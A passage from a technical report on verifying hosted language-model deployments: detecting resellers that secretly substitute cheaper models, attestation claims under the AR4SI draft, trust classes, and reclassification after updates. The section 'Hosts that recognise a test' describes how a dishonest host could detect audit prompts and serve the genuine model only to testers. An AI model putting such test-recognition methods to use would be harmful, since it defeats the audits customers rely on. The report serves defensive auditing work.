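Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test could reliably catch a determined host, and that TEEs offered the most robust alternative. Attestation removes the need to infer the model from a sample of answers, and in their test it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. But it requires the host's cooperation, which D's customers don't have.

Cruder substitutions are easier to find. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted 24 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular reseller, and 11 did not match the advertised model. The model that two resellers advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled trial, the fingerprinting method wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints, or about one in every 24. The 11 failures are therefore unlikely to be mostly chance, though the method may make more mistakes on real services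 than in the trial.

The choice of questions also affects whether a tester can detect a swapped model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score 44.61% and 42.93% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so a tester using it could easily miss a swap. The gap is wider on AIME, a math competition, where they score 14.44% and 3.33%. More expensive endpoints were no closer to the official API in accuracy.

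### Allowing for honest differences

Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU server changes the order depending on how many requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change which token is chosen when two have nearly equal scores. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one engine answered the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness turned off and produced 80 different texts.

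Hosts also choose different precisions and software. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared hosts offering the same open model and distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, because of differences in quantization and low-level GPU code. A very sensitive test will therefore flag many hosts that are running the advertised model. Before the test starts, the tester has to decide which differences are acceptable.

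Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, made the comparison cheaper for the host's customers. Their test works as follows:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the host, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with a trusted local copy.
3. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens its tokens tend to fall.
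4. Find where the host's answer ranks among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 63 of them, its rank is 0.63.
5. Check whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are the same.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. The average was 39–64% for 4-bit copies of three models, but 5–13% for 8-bit copies. Hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits were easier to detect, at 86–90%.

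The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial formatting than the older distribution test. When one host left out a space at the start of each answer, the older test flagged it every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. With the space restored, the older test's rate fell to 21%.

A stronger method appeared in October 2026. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the observation that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, whereas occasional substitution adds a few answers that look strange. They score each answer under the advertised model:

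score = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

"Surprise" measures how unlikely an answer's tokens are under the model. If the expected surprise is 40, the standard deviation is 5 and an answer's surprise is 58, its score is (58 − 40) / 5 = 3.6. The method first finds the temperature (the setting for randomness) that brings the batch's average score closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3.

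The tester sets the threshold by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the highest number of strange answers that any of them produces. In one test with 200 requests, the threshold was seven. A host that replaced 10% of the answers, or about 20, would be flagged if more than seven of the 200 answers were strange.

Mei and colleagues checked 26 honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% at each. They then mixed in real answers from other models. The table gives the chance of detection when 10% of the answers came from a close relative of the advertised model.

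| Advertised model and substitute | Answers | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, replaced by its previous release | Short | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| The same | Long | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| The same, from the developer's own platform | Long | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma, replaced by a cheaper sibling | Short | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| The same | Long | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Adapted versions of the rank test and the distribution test, given the same set of honest configurations and 200 requests, never detected 10% substitution in the short-answer trials. A 200-request audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges.

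The third row is an important exception because the method almost never detected the older Qwen model from that source, even when it supplied a quarter of the long answers. Endpoints that used 4-bit weights also passed the short-answer test. Without the configurations that discourage repetition, the method would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time in that test. A tester who omits a common setting from the list can therefore accuse an honest host.

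The tester can use much less data if the host cooperates. Karvonen and colleagues have the host and the tester use the same random seed, which determines the random numbers used to pick each token. The tester feeds the host's answer into a trusted copy and checks which token the copy would have picked at each position. Because the copy follows the host's answer, an early difference doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, as it would if the two wrote separate answers. More than 98% of tokens match when the host is honest, and the method separated 4-bit models from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For an open model such as D's, a customer can do something similar without a shared seed by requesting answers with randomness turned off.

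### Hosts that recognise a test

All these tests depend on the host treating them like any other request. A dishonest host could keep one genuine copy of the model for tests and serve everyone else a cheaper one. To recognize tests, it could store hashes of published benchmark questions, look for prompts that resemble them, or watch for the same prompt arriving many times. EvalScope's version of the K2 Vendor Verifier uses 2,000 public prompts, so a host could store hashes of all of them.

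Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, distinguishes hosts that ignore the possibility of a test, hosts that filter out known test prompts, and hosts that imitate the advertised model's answers. Bruckner proposes getting past filters with trivial questions that the tester can reword each time, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Each model gives some answers much more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. With about 120 one-word answers, the method could be set to wrongly reject 10.6% of honest claims and wrongly accept 10.6% of false ones. These error rates are low enough to help choose which hosts to examine more closely, but too high to prove that a host is lying. A burst of 120 requests for random words may also look odd, so the tester should spread them among normal traffic.

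Bruckner argues that a host able to imitate the model on any such question would in effect be running the model. That seems too optimistic, because the host only has to imitate the kinds of answers that testers examine. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, passed fingerprinting tests as a stronger one.

Ordinary prompts sent once each are harder to filter, and both the rank test and API-TAIL can use them. Zhu and colleagues have not tested their method against a host that knows how it works, which might send the cheaper model only the prompts for which it expects normal-looking answers. D's customer could also apply API-TAIL to answers it received last month. The host can't change those answers, and nothing marked the requests as a test, but the customer needs a trusted copy of the model to score them.

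A customer can also compare a host's results on published questions with its results on new ones of similar difficulty. If the host matches the reference on the published set but scores well below it on the new set, it may be recognising the published questions.

Another approach is to make the host commit to its work before it knows what the tester will check. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes that the host record features of the model's internal activity at each position in the answer, then send the root of a hash tree over them before the tester chooses which positions to inspect. A different model would normally produce different features. The host could run the real model just to generate the right ones, but this would take about as much computation as honest service and remove the reason to cheat.

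The commitment adds 224 bytes to each request and at most 2.1% overhead when the server handles 32 requests together. It protects only the sessions that include it, so a host could still use the cheap model for other sessions. D's customer would have to require a commitment with every answer and inspect a random sample of the commitments.

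## Combining the evidence into a trust class

B's owner may hold a processor quote, eight GPU reports, a weight digest, a list of known chips, an auditor's report on the building and a log of key releases. The key broker still has to decide whether to release the key, and the hospital has to decide whether to send its prompts, so both need a rule that combines these findings into one trust class.

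The closest thing to a shared vocabulary is *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body that is usually called AR4SI. It defines a common set of conclusions that a verifier can report about a machine, so that a relying party doesn't have to learn every chip vendor's terms.

AR4SI is a working document, not a standard. Version 10 came out on 18 May 2026 and expires on 19 November, after the usual six months for such drafts. Voit and colleagues let version 9 lapse in February 2026 before replacing it, so an expiry does not necessarily mean that work has stopped. Version 10's security considerations section contains only placeholder text. AR4SI is written for machines that connect to one another over a network, and none of its claims mentions an AI model.

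### Eight claims and four tiers

A verifier using AR4SI reports up to eight claims, which together form a trustworthiness vector. Each claim is about one aspect of the machine and has a whole number as its value.

| Claim | Affirming values | Worse values |
|---|---|---|
| instance-identity | The verifier recognises this particular machine and knows of no compromise (2) | Recognised but untrustworthy (96); unrecognised, though it should be known (97) |
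| configuration | Approved settings (2); settings that expose no known vulnerability (3) | Known vulnerabilities (32); some security settings unavailable to the verifier (36); unacceptable vulnerabilities (96) |
| executables | Only approved programs, files and other objects loaded during and after boot (2); only approved programs loaded during boot (3) | Genuine but with known bugs (32); unrecognised objects in memory (33); contraindicated objects in memory (96) |
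| file-system | Only approved files in the directories checked (2) | Unrecognised files (32); contraindicated files (96) |
| hardware | Genuine and supported (2) | Genuine but with known vulnerabilities (32); recognised but contraindicated (96); unrecognised (97) |
| runtime-opaque | Memory encrypted and hidden from the host's operating system and hypervisor (2) | Hidden from other programs and VMs but not from the host's administrator (32); unacceptably visible (96) |
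| storage-opaque | Stored secrets encrypted with keys that never leave the protected hardware (2) | Encrypted without hardware-backed keys (32); unencrypted secrets (96) |
| sourced-data | All essential outside data comes from machines that passed attestation themselves (2) | Unattested sources (32); contraindicated sources (96) |

The numbers fall into four tiers. The draft defines the reasons numbered 2 and up, and a vendor or owner adds those numbered −2 and down.

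| Tier | Standard values | Non-standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | – | The verifier reached no conclusion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier supports the claim |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The machine is untrustworthy in this respect |

In the lowest tier, 0 means the verifier had too little evidence, 1 means it could not interpret the evidence, and −1 means it malfunctioned. The numbers are codes and do not measure quality, so a 3 is not better than a 2.

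Each claim gets one value, set by the worst applicable finding. The verifier has to look first for a contraindicated reason, then for a warning, then for an affirming reason. Suppose B has loaded an approved inference engine, a library with a known bug, and an adapter that the owner has banned. The verifier would score these 2, 32 and 96, so the executables claim gets 96.

A companion draft, *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026), applies the same principle to the whole machine. It defines a signed message in which each part has an overall status no better than its worst claim. The machine's status can be no better than that of its worst part, so one contraindicated GPU out of eight makes B contraindicated.

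### Where weights and the serving stack fit

The table gives the nearest claim for each part of an AI deployment.

| Part | Nearest claim | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and GPUs | hardware, runtime-opaque | Neither shows whether the parts are in the same machine |
| The chips on B's list | instance-identity | It identifies the chip but not who can open the case |
| Operating system, drivers, inference engine | executables | Approved code can still copy prompts |
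| Weights | executables, file-system or sourced-data | The three can give different verdicts |
| Adapters | executables | The server may load one after the verdict |
| Tokenizer and chat template | executables or file-system | A template is both a file and a small program |
| Engine settings and system prompt | configuration | A 3 rules out known vulnerabilities but not a change in behaviour |
| Encrypted weights and keys | storage-opaque | The serving program has to use the encryption that the hardware offers |

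The result can depend on which claim is used for the weights. Suppose B reads its weights from ordinary cloud storage and checks every block against the approved root hash. The weights get a 2 under executables or file-system because only approved files are present, but a 32 under sourced-data because the storage service has not attested itself. That warning would be misleading, since the hash check would catch any change the storage service made, and it would lead a broker that made sourced-data mandatory to refuse a sound deployment.

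The executables claim seems the best place for the weights, because it covers what the machine has loaded into memory. The policy should require a 2 and reject a 3, since a 3 covers only what is loaded during boot and B loads its weights later. The policy should also establish what the verifier means by a 2. Confidential Containers' *Policies*, the documentation of an open-source project for running software in TEEs, describes a 2 as covering approved executables loaded during boot, which is AR4SI's definition of a 3. A verifier that follows that description could give a 2 without having checked the weights. Voit and colleagues leave it to each verifier to publish which checks support its claims, so the hospital should ask for that list.

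Even a correct verdict on executables is too coarse, because a 33 could mean that B has loaded an unfamiliar log file or an unfamiliar model. The owner should therefore report the weight digest as an extra claim. Under the rules of Fossati and colleagues, a receiver ignores any claim it does not know, so the hospital also has to configure its software to require the digest.

Several individual proposals would standardize where the model's digest is recorded. IETF's *Agentic EAT Cap Attest* (2025) has a field for a hash or identifier of the model. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes claims for the integrity of model parameters, the origin of training data and the limits on what data an agent may use. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) would bind the model's identity, hashes of the input and output, and details of the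 platform's attestation into one signed receipt. A later version also names the hashing scheme that produced the model's digest.

The closest match to B's hardware is in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. The profile combines AR4SI vectors for a TDX machine, its guest software and its NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's cloud. It adds a field that records whether all the parts are provably bound together, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The relying party is supposed to release its secrets only if every part is both bound and trusted. The profile has no claim for model weights.

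B's owner would have to check two of the profile's assumptions: that the set of GPUs stays fixed after start-up, and that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. If B splits its model across eight GPUs that exchange intermediate results over NVLink, it breaks the second assumption, and an affirming result would not cover what B does.

The sample result from Kostal and colleagues also shows why a policy should check the evidence as well as the number. It gives the TDX hardware a 2 but lists the platform's security status as "OutOfDate", with two security advisories. If those advisories describe vulnerabilities that affect the machine, AR4SI's worst-finding rule requires a 32.

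### Custody and control of the policy

AR4SI has no claim for physical custody, so C's machine could receive a 2 for hardware, instance-identity and runtime-opaque even while the customer has the case open and a probe on the memory.

The assessment needs its own entry for custody, because the hardware claim does not separate B from C. In that claim, 32 is a warning that genuine hardware has known vulnerabilities. TEE.fail affects every generation of Xeon processor on Intel's list, so a strict verifier would have to give nearly every TDX server a 32, including those in guarded buildings. A verifier that follows Intel's own status would give an up-to-date server a 2, because Intel excludes physical attacks.

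The trust class also needs to account for who may change the rules. The format of Fossati and colleagues can include the name of the policy that the verifier applied, but not who can edit that policy. In Confidential Containers, an attestation policy turns evidence into a vector, and a separate resource policy decides which secrets a machine with that vector may receive. Anyone with the administrator's private key can replace either policy, and so could make the verifier rate any machine as "affirming" without any change to the machine.

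Contrast, a confidential computing product from Edgeless Systems, records part of this information. The manifest that defines an approved deployment also lists digests of the keys that may authorise later changes to it. A relying party could compare that list with the people it expects to have control, but would still have to find out who holds each key.

### Mandatory claims, scores and levels

Voit and colleagues suggest a simple way for the relying party to decide whether to allow an interaction. It first discards claims that it does not accept from this verifier, that its policy does not use, or that the type of machine cannot support. For example, a TPM alone cannot show that memory is hidden from the host. The relying party then allows the interaction only if every mandatory claim is affirming and no disqualifying claim is contraindicated. If too much time has passed since the verifier's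 check, the relying party treats the whole vector of claims as empty.

"Mandatory" and "disqualifying" are easy to confuse. A disqualifying claim blocks the interaction only at 96 or above (or the non-standard equivalent). If the key broker lists runtime-opaque as disqualifying but not as mandatory, it will release the key to a machine rated 32, whose administrator can read the decrypted weights.

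A weighted score is flawed because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses, even though this makes it look more flexible. One such score would average all eight claims, with 100 points for an affirming claim, 50 for a warning and 0 for a contraindicated claim.

| Machine | Affirming | Warning | Contraindicated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host can read its memory | 7 | 0 | 1 | 87.5 |
| Two minor warnings | 6 | 2 | 0 | 87.5 |
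| Four minor warnings | 4 | 4 | 0 | 75 |

With a pass mark of 80, the machine that exposes all its weights and prompts passes, and the one with four minor warnings fails. The first machine's seven good findings do not protect data that the host can already read.

Changing the weighting does not solve this. At a pass mark of 80, a failed claim can block the machine by itself only if it carries more than 20% of the total weight, and at most four claims can carry that much. With equal weights, raising the pass mark above 87.5 would let any one failure block the machine, but two minor warnings would block it too. A score is more useful for choosing between machines that have already met every mandatory requirement.

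Unlike a score or a flat list of claims, ordered levels reflect the fact that some checks depend on others. *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* (Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, SysTEX workshop, 2024) defines five attestation levels for confidential VMs, each of which includes the levels below it.

| Level | What the verifier has confirmed |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
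| AL1 | The VM runs in a genuine, up-to-date TEE |
| AL2 | It started with the expected firmware |
| AL3 | It loaded the expected kernel, initial file system and kernel settings |
| AL4 | It loaded the expected operating system and applications |

Checking only part of a VM can be as bad as not checking it. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a verifier that checks a VM only up to AL2. An attacker lets the approved firmware load a malicious operating system, which requests a signed report containing the attacker's public key. The verifier sees a genuine TEE with the right firmware and opens an encrypted connection to the attacker, whose own computer need not have any protection. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the verifier is basically no safer than without attestation, so a score that gave this machine partial credit would be misleading.

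Scopelliti and colleagues also separate the nominal level, which a customer can reach by trusting the cloud company's software and reports, from the trustworthy level, which the customer can reach without that trust. In March 2024, the AMD-based confidential VMs of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all had a nominal level of 4, but their trustworthy levels were 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Microsoft scored lowest because its customers could get only a report made at boot, which did not include a nonce of their own, so they could not rule out a replay. Scopelliti and colleagues expected these results to become outdated, and they are not a sound basis for choosing a cloud today.

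The distinction is still useful for B. If the cloud company supplies firmware that no outsider can inspect, B could be at level 4 for a hospital that trusts the company and at level 1 for one that treats it as an adversary.

The levels cover only the boot and what it loads, not custody or who controls the keys, so B and C would reach the same level. It therefore makes sense to use levels to order the software checks, and to treat the highest level needed as one mandatory requirement among several.

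### Missing evidence

Voit and colleagues want a relying party to treat a 0 exactly as if the verifier had made no claim. This is sensible because a missing claim is not a sign of an attack, but software can easily treat a missing claim as a pass.

Veraison, an open-source project that builds verifiers, provides a function that lowers a machine's overall status to that of its worst claim. The function skips claims in the "none" tier, so a machine with one affirming claim and seven "none" claims can still be rated "affirming". Fossati and colleagues give an example in which a protected workload is affirming on instance-identity alone. They explain that the verifier may not have the reference values for the workload's software, in which case the relying party has to complete the appraisal. If B's key broker read only the overall status, it could release the key to software that nobody had checked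 against reference values.

Sample policies can leave similar gaps. One example from Confidential Containers releases a secret if the first processor's status is "affirming". Used for B, that rule would leave the eight GPU reports unchecked. The project's default resource policy is even looser and accepts any real TEE, regardless of the software it runs.

Another approach is to assume the worst until evidence arrives. The sample policy in Red Hat's *配置信任值、策略和 secret*, from the Chinese edition of its manual, starts executables at 33, hardware at 97 and configuration at 36. It improves the executables value to 3 only if the launch measurement matches a reference value, so missing evidence never counts as a pass. However, a machine running unknown software gets the same 33 as one whose owner forgot to enter the reference values, although the first needs an investigation and the second can be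 fixed in a few minutes.

It is better to record missing evidence as no finding. A blank mandatory claim is not affirming, so the deployment does not reach the class, but the record still shows that nobody found a fault. Under this rule, an operator also gains nothing by withholding evidence. If the score were averaged only over the claims that the verifier made, the operator of the machine with two minor warnings could withhold the evidence behind them and raise its score from 87.5 to 100.

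### Whether agreement with peers can raise a class

A passed comparison should arguably count in a deployment's favour. Suppose 20 of 100 hosts secretly use a cheaper model, and an output test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest hosts. Then 76 of the 80 honest hosts pass, along with two of the 20 dishonest ones. A customer who picks a host that passed has a 2.6% chance of being cheated (2 out of 78), compared with 20% before the test.

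But the 90% holds only if hosts treat the test like any other request. If the dishonest hosts recognise it and answer with the real model, 19 of the 20 pass, the same rate as honest hosts. The customer's chance of being cheated is then 19 out of 95, still 20%. A dishonest host can choose to do this, and the customer cannot tell whether it has.

Matching measurements are no better as grounds for a higher class, since copies from one compromised build server would also match.

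For these reasons, peer comparison should be used to lower a deployment's trust class but never to raise it. An unexplained difference in measurements should lower the class immediately, while a difference in outputs should lower it only after a second test confirms the result. The customer should keep sensitive work off the host while waiting for that test.

Under this rule, D cannot earn a higher class by passing more tests. That seems right for confidential work, because the hosting company could read the prompts and still pass every test. The rule is harsher for work that needs only the right model, though customers can still use passed tests to choose between hosts in the same class.

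If the hospital rebuilds B's image from published source code and gets the same hash, B's class may rise. This is consistent with the rule because the hospital now has its own reference value, not just evidence that two running copies agree.

### A decision procedure

The classes and steps below are this report's own synthesis, and no standards body has adopted them. They use AR4SI's rule on mandatory claims and the idea of ordered levels.

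| Class | When it applies | What the relying party does |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Evidence supports every mandatory statement, and there is no disqualifying finding | Releases the key or sends the data |
| Conditional | A stated measure or a written acceptance of risk covers each warning or gap | Does the same while the condition holds |
| Unproven | A mandatory statement has a warning or no finding, and nothing covers it | Waits and asks for evidence |
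| Refused | Evidence shows that a mandatory statement is false, or there is another disqualifying finding | Stays away until the deployment changes |

Deployments in the last two classes do not receive the key or the data. The classes are separate because new evidence can be enough to raise an "unproven" deployment to a higher class, while a refused deployment must be repaired, moved or put to a different use.

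1. Write down the asset, the adversary and the use.
2. List the statements that must be true. Start with the AR4SI claims that matter, and add the weight digest, custody, and control over the keys and policies. Give the exact values that count, such as 2 but not 3 for executables.
3. List the findings that would rule the deployment out even if every mandatory statement held.
4. Cross out any evidence that the adversary could have forged or that depends on the adversary's word.
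5. Check the software from the hardware upwards. If one layer fails or has no evidence, record no finding for the layers that depend on it.
6. Give each statement its worst applicable finding, and leave it blank if no evidence remains.
7. Read off the class from the table. For a conditional class, name the person who accepted the risk and the date on which that acceptance ends.
8. Apply any peer comparison last. A confirmed mismatch lowers the class, and a match leaves it where it was.
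9. Record the class together with the adversary, the use and the events that would cancel it.

Step 4 accounts for most of the disagreement between relying parties. An auditor's report can be good evidence for one party and worthless to another, depending on who paid the auditor and who the adversary is.

### The four deployments, classified twice

Suppose A has signed software, boot measurements and a rule that logging in to a host requires a second person's approval, but no TEE. B has a complete attestation that includes all eight GPUs and the weight digest, processors on the cloud company's signed list, and an audited building. Its key broker is outside the cloud, and two people must sign any change to the key policy. C has the same attestation and key policy, but is in the hospital's server room. The only evidence for D is its answers, which have so far matched those of a trusted copy.

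For the model owner, the asset is the secrecy of the weights.

| Deployment | Adversary | What decides the class | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One of the owner's own employees | Administrators could read the memory, but none can log in alone | Conditional |
| B | The cloud company's administrators | Evidence supports every mandatory statement, including custody | Accepted |
| C | The customer | The customer can open the machine and extract its attestation key | Refused |
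| D | Nobody | The weights are public | None needed |

The hospital is the outside data owner. For patient records, it needs the prompts to stay secret from everyone else. For press releases, it has no secrets to protect and an employee reads every draft, so its mandatory list is empty and only a disqualifying finding, such as a confirmed mismatch in outputs, would rule out a deployment.

| Deployment | Adversary | What decides the class for patient records | Patient records | Press releases |
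|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model owner's staff | Two of them together can read the prompts | Refused | Accepted |
| B | The cloud company and the model owner | The cloud company is shut out, but nobody independent has examined the serving program | Unproven | Accepted |
| C | The model owner | The same program is unexamined, but the hospital controls its network connection | Conditional | Accepted |
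| D | The hosting company | It can read every prompt | Refused | Accepted |

A's two-person rule helps the owner and does nothing for the hospital, because both people work for the hospital's adversary.

B's attestation is equally valid for the owner and the hospital, but only the owner knows what the serving program does. The hospital knows only that the program matches a hash the owner chose. If the owner published the source code with a reproducible build, or let an auditor the hospital trusts examine it, B could move from "unproven" to "accepted" without any change to the machine.

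C gets the owner's worst class, but it gets the hospital's best class for patient records if the hospital's firewall blocks every outgoing connection except the one to the key broker. A malicious serving program could still hide pieces of a prompt in its messages to the broker, so the hospital should also limit the size and number of those messages.

More attestation would not improve C's class for the owner, because every additional report would come from a machine that the customer can open.

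The class the owner gives B also depends on the adversary in the table. If the adversary were a state that can compel the cloud company, step 4 would remove the company's signed list and its assurances about the building, and the owner would have to refuse B as well.

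## Reclassifying a deployment after an update

B's owner classed it as "accepted" based on one image, one set of weights, eight known GPUs, one building and one key policy. Next month an engineer may patch the inference engine, NVIDIA may release a new driver and the owner may finish a better model. The "accepted" classification applies only to the earlier state, so it does not carry over to an updated deployment.

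Even if a deployment doesn't change, its class can also go out of date as people learn more about the deployment. Someone may publish a flaw in the processor or discover that an administrator's password was stolen months ago. The record of a class should therefore give the exact digests it applies to and an end date. With a 30-day limit, someone has to look for new flaws at least once a month even if there is no update.

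### What each change cancels

After a change, it is more practical to repeat only the checks that concern the changed part, and any that depend on them, than to repeat the whole assessment. A full reassessment every time would be safe but slow, and an organisation that finds it too slow may stop doing it.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
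| New weights | Weight digest, test results, output baselines | Hardware, custody, review of the serving program | Digest, tests, comparison with a new reference |
| New adapter | Manifest hash, test results | Digest of the main weights, hardware, custody | Manifest, tests with the adapter loaded |
| Quantization | Weight digest or engine settings, test results | Hardware, custody, the original model's digest | Record of the conversion, tests of the smaller copy |
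| Chat template | Template hash, test results | Weight digest, hardware, custody | Review of the template as code, tests |
| Engine patch | Image measurement, code review, test results | Weight digest, custody, list of chips | Review of the change, build, attestation, short output test |
| Driver or firmware | Boot or GPU measurements | Weight digest, custody, review of the serving program | Full attestation, short output test |
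| Key policy | Findings on who can unlock or change the deployment | Measurements, weight digest, custody | Review of the policy and its signers, key-release log |
| New operator | Custody, site audit, signed list of chips | Weight digest, review of the serving program | Factory reset, new list, site audit, attestation, access rights |
| Newly published flaw | Every finding that relied on the flawed part | Findings that did not rely on it | Search for affected releases, new appraisal |

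For most updates in the table, earlier test results no longer apply because a model's answers depend on more than its weights, as the vLLM engineer's repairs to Kimi's chat template showed. An engine patch may need only a short output test, but the owner should not present the old score as the new release's score.

A new measurement does not show how large the change was, so the reviewer has to compare the old and new source code, then confirm that the new binary was built from the new source.

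A change of operator can be hard to notice because the software may stay the same. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of confidential VMs on machines owned by anonymous providers. Its key service ties each VM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. If the address changes for any reason, the VM becomes permanently inaccessible and the provider has to request a new one. This makes it harder to copy a VM to another site, but an address is a crude sign of who controls the machine. An internet company can change the address while the machine stays in place, and a provider could sell the machine along with its connection without the address changing.

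### A flaw in an unchanged deployment

The publication of TEE.fail in 2025 gave model owners with weights on a customer's premises good reason to lower the deployment's class. The servers had not changed, and a TDX machine could still produce the same measurements as before.

Software flaws are more common. Suppose someone publishes a flaw in a library inside B's serving program. The executables claim falls from 2 (approved) to 32 (genuine but with known bugs), although the evidence is identical. The owner then has four jobs:

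1. Find every approved release that contains the library. A hash of the finished image is no help with this, so the owner needs a list of the components in each build.
2. Decide whether the adversary could exploit the flaw. If it requires a login on the VM, and the image has no login, the class may stand.
3. If the adversary could exploit it, lower the class immediately instead of waiting for a patch.
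4. Work out how long the flaw has been present and what may have leaked. The owner can replace keys and certificates but cannot take back weights or prompts.

The fourth job is easy to neglect once a patch is available. Once patched, B may qualify for its old class from today, but the patch doesn't resolve doubts about last month's prompts.

Sometimes the flaw is in a component that outsiders cannot inspect. *Security Model*, the AI developer Cohere's documentation for its encrypted inference service, acknowledges that some firmware from the hardware vendor and the cloud provider is closed source. Attestation shows that this firmware is genuine and identifies its version. A customer probably couldn't have found a flaw in the firmware, but once the vendor announces one, the customer can use the version number to check whether its own service has that flaw.

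### Exact hashes or a named signer

A relying party can either accept only updates whose hashes are on a list it keeps, or accept any update with a valid signature from a named party, such as the model owner.

Exact hashes give the hospital the most control, but they can delay urgent repairs. If the owner patches a serious flaw on Friday night and the hospital's reviewer returns on Monday, the hospital's software would accept the vulnerable release and reject the repaired one all weekend. If 50 customers keep their own lists of approved hashes, the owner has to wait for all 50 to update them or run both releases.

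Under the signer rule, anything the signer approves works at once, including the patch, a different model, or a program that copies prompts. This rule can suit B's key broker, because the weights belong to the signer and two people must approve each release. But it doesn't protect the hospital against the model owner, which is one of the hospital's adversaries.

*Complete Chain of Trust*, a security checklist from Phala, which hosts confidential VMs, is an example of the stricter approach. Phala keeps separate lists of approved hashes for applications, operating systems and key services. Customers must identify each container image by its digest, not by a tag such as "latest", because a tag can later point to different software. For Intel's firmware, the check is instead whether the security version includes the latest patches.

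The lists are stored in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. Whoever controls a contract may be able to add a hash to its list, so customers following the checklist find out who owns the contract and how its rules can change. If one developer can add hashes alone, the hash list is effectively a signer rule, except that the developer has to add each new hash to the list.

A deployment can pass every check and still be compromised, contrary to Phala's argument. An approved program may contain an undiscovered flaw, and a valid Intel signature does not always come from genuine, protected hardware. Chuang and colleagues forged such signatures in their tests of dstack, the toolkit that Phala uses.

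The hospital could combine the two rules. It could require exact hashes for the weights, chat template and serving program, but accept signed driver and firmware updates from NVIDIA and Intel, whose hardware it already has to trust. For emergencies, it could agree in advance to accept a signed patch to the serving program for 72 hours, if the owner publishes the changed source code at the same time. B's class would be "conditional" during those hours and would lapse if nobody finished the review.

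### Old releases with valid signatures

Old signatures stay valid, so an attacker who cannot forge a new release may try a rollback attack, which brings back an old release with a known flaw. The host is well placed to do this because, as Cohere notes, the operator can still stop and restart a protected environment.

Under the exact-hash rule, the relying party prevents a rollback by deleting the old hash. Under the signer rule, it needs to reject any release whose security version is below a set minimum. The owner raises the security version only when older releases have become unsafe.

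| Release | Security version | Reason for the release |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7 | Fixes a leak in release 40 |
| 42 | 7 | Faster, with no security change |
| 43 | 8 | Fixes a leak in releases 41 and 42 |

If release 42 gives poor answers, the engineers can return to release 41 because both have security version 7. Once release 43 is running everywhere, the owner raises the minimum security version to 8, and the broker then refuses 41 and 42 even though their signatures are valid. If the minimum followed the release number instead, the engineers could not go back after any update.

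The minimum must be stored where the attacker cannot reset it. If B kept it on its own disk, the host could restore an old copy of the disk, and the old minimum with it. The broker is a better place, but restoring the broker's database from a backup could also bring back old rules. The policy therefore needs its own version number, which the staff should check after any recovery.

### Separate approval of weights and code

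Weights and code usually change for different reasons and need different reviewers. Security engineers can judge a patch to the inference engine in an afternoon without knowing whether a new model gives good medical advice. Approving the two separately lets an urgent patch go out without waiting for a new model evaluation.

But separate lists can allow combinations that nobody has tested. Three approved sets of weights and four approved programs make 12 pairs, and the owner may have tested only four or five. A signed release record can list the permitted pairs. For an urgent patch, the owner would add only the pair that combines the patched program with the current weights.

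Signing code and weights with separate keys also limits what a thief can do with one key, but the code key is more powerful. The serving program checks the weight digest, so someone with the code key could approve a program that skips this check and loads any model. Someone with only the weight key cannot change the program, provided that the weight format, unlike pickle, cannot contain code. The owner should therefore put stricter controls on the code key. Both the code review and the weight review should cover the chat template, which is itself a small program.

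### A staged update of 1,000 machines

Suppose B has grown into a service of 1,000 confidential VMs that answers a million requests a day, and the owner wants to replace the serving program. Updating all the machines at once would expose every customer to any mistake, so the owner updates them in stages. For a limited time, the broker and the customers accept both the old digest and the new one.

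| Day | Old release | New release | Approved digests | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | Old | Two people approve the new digest and an end date for the old one |
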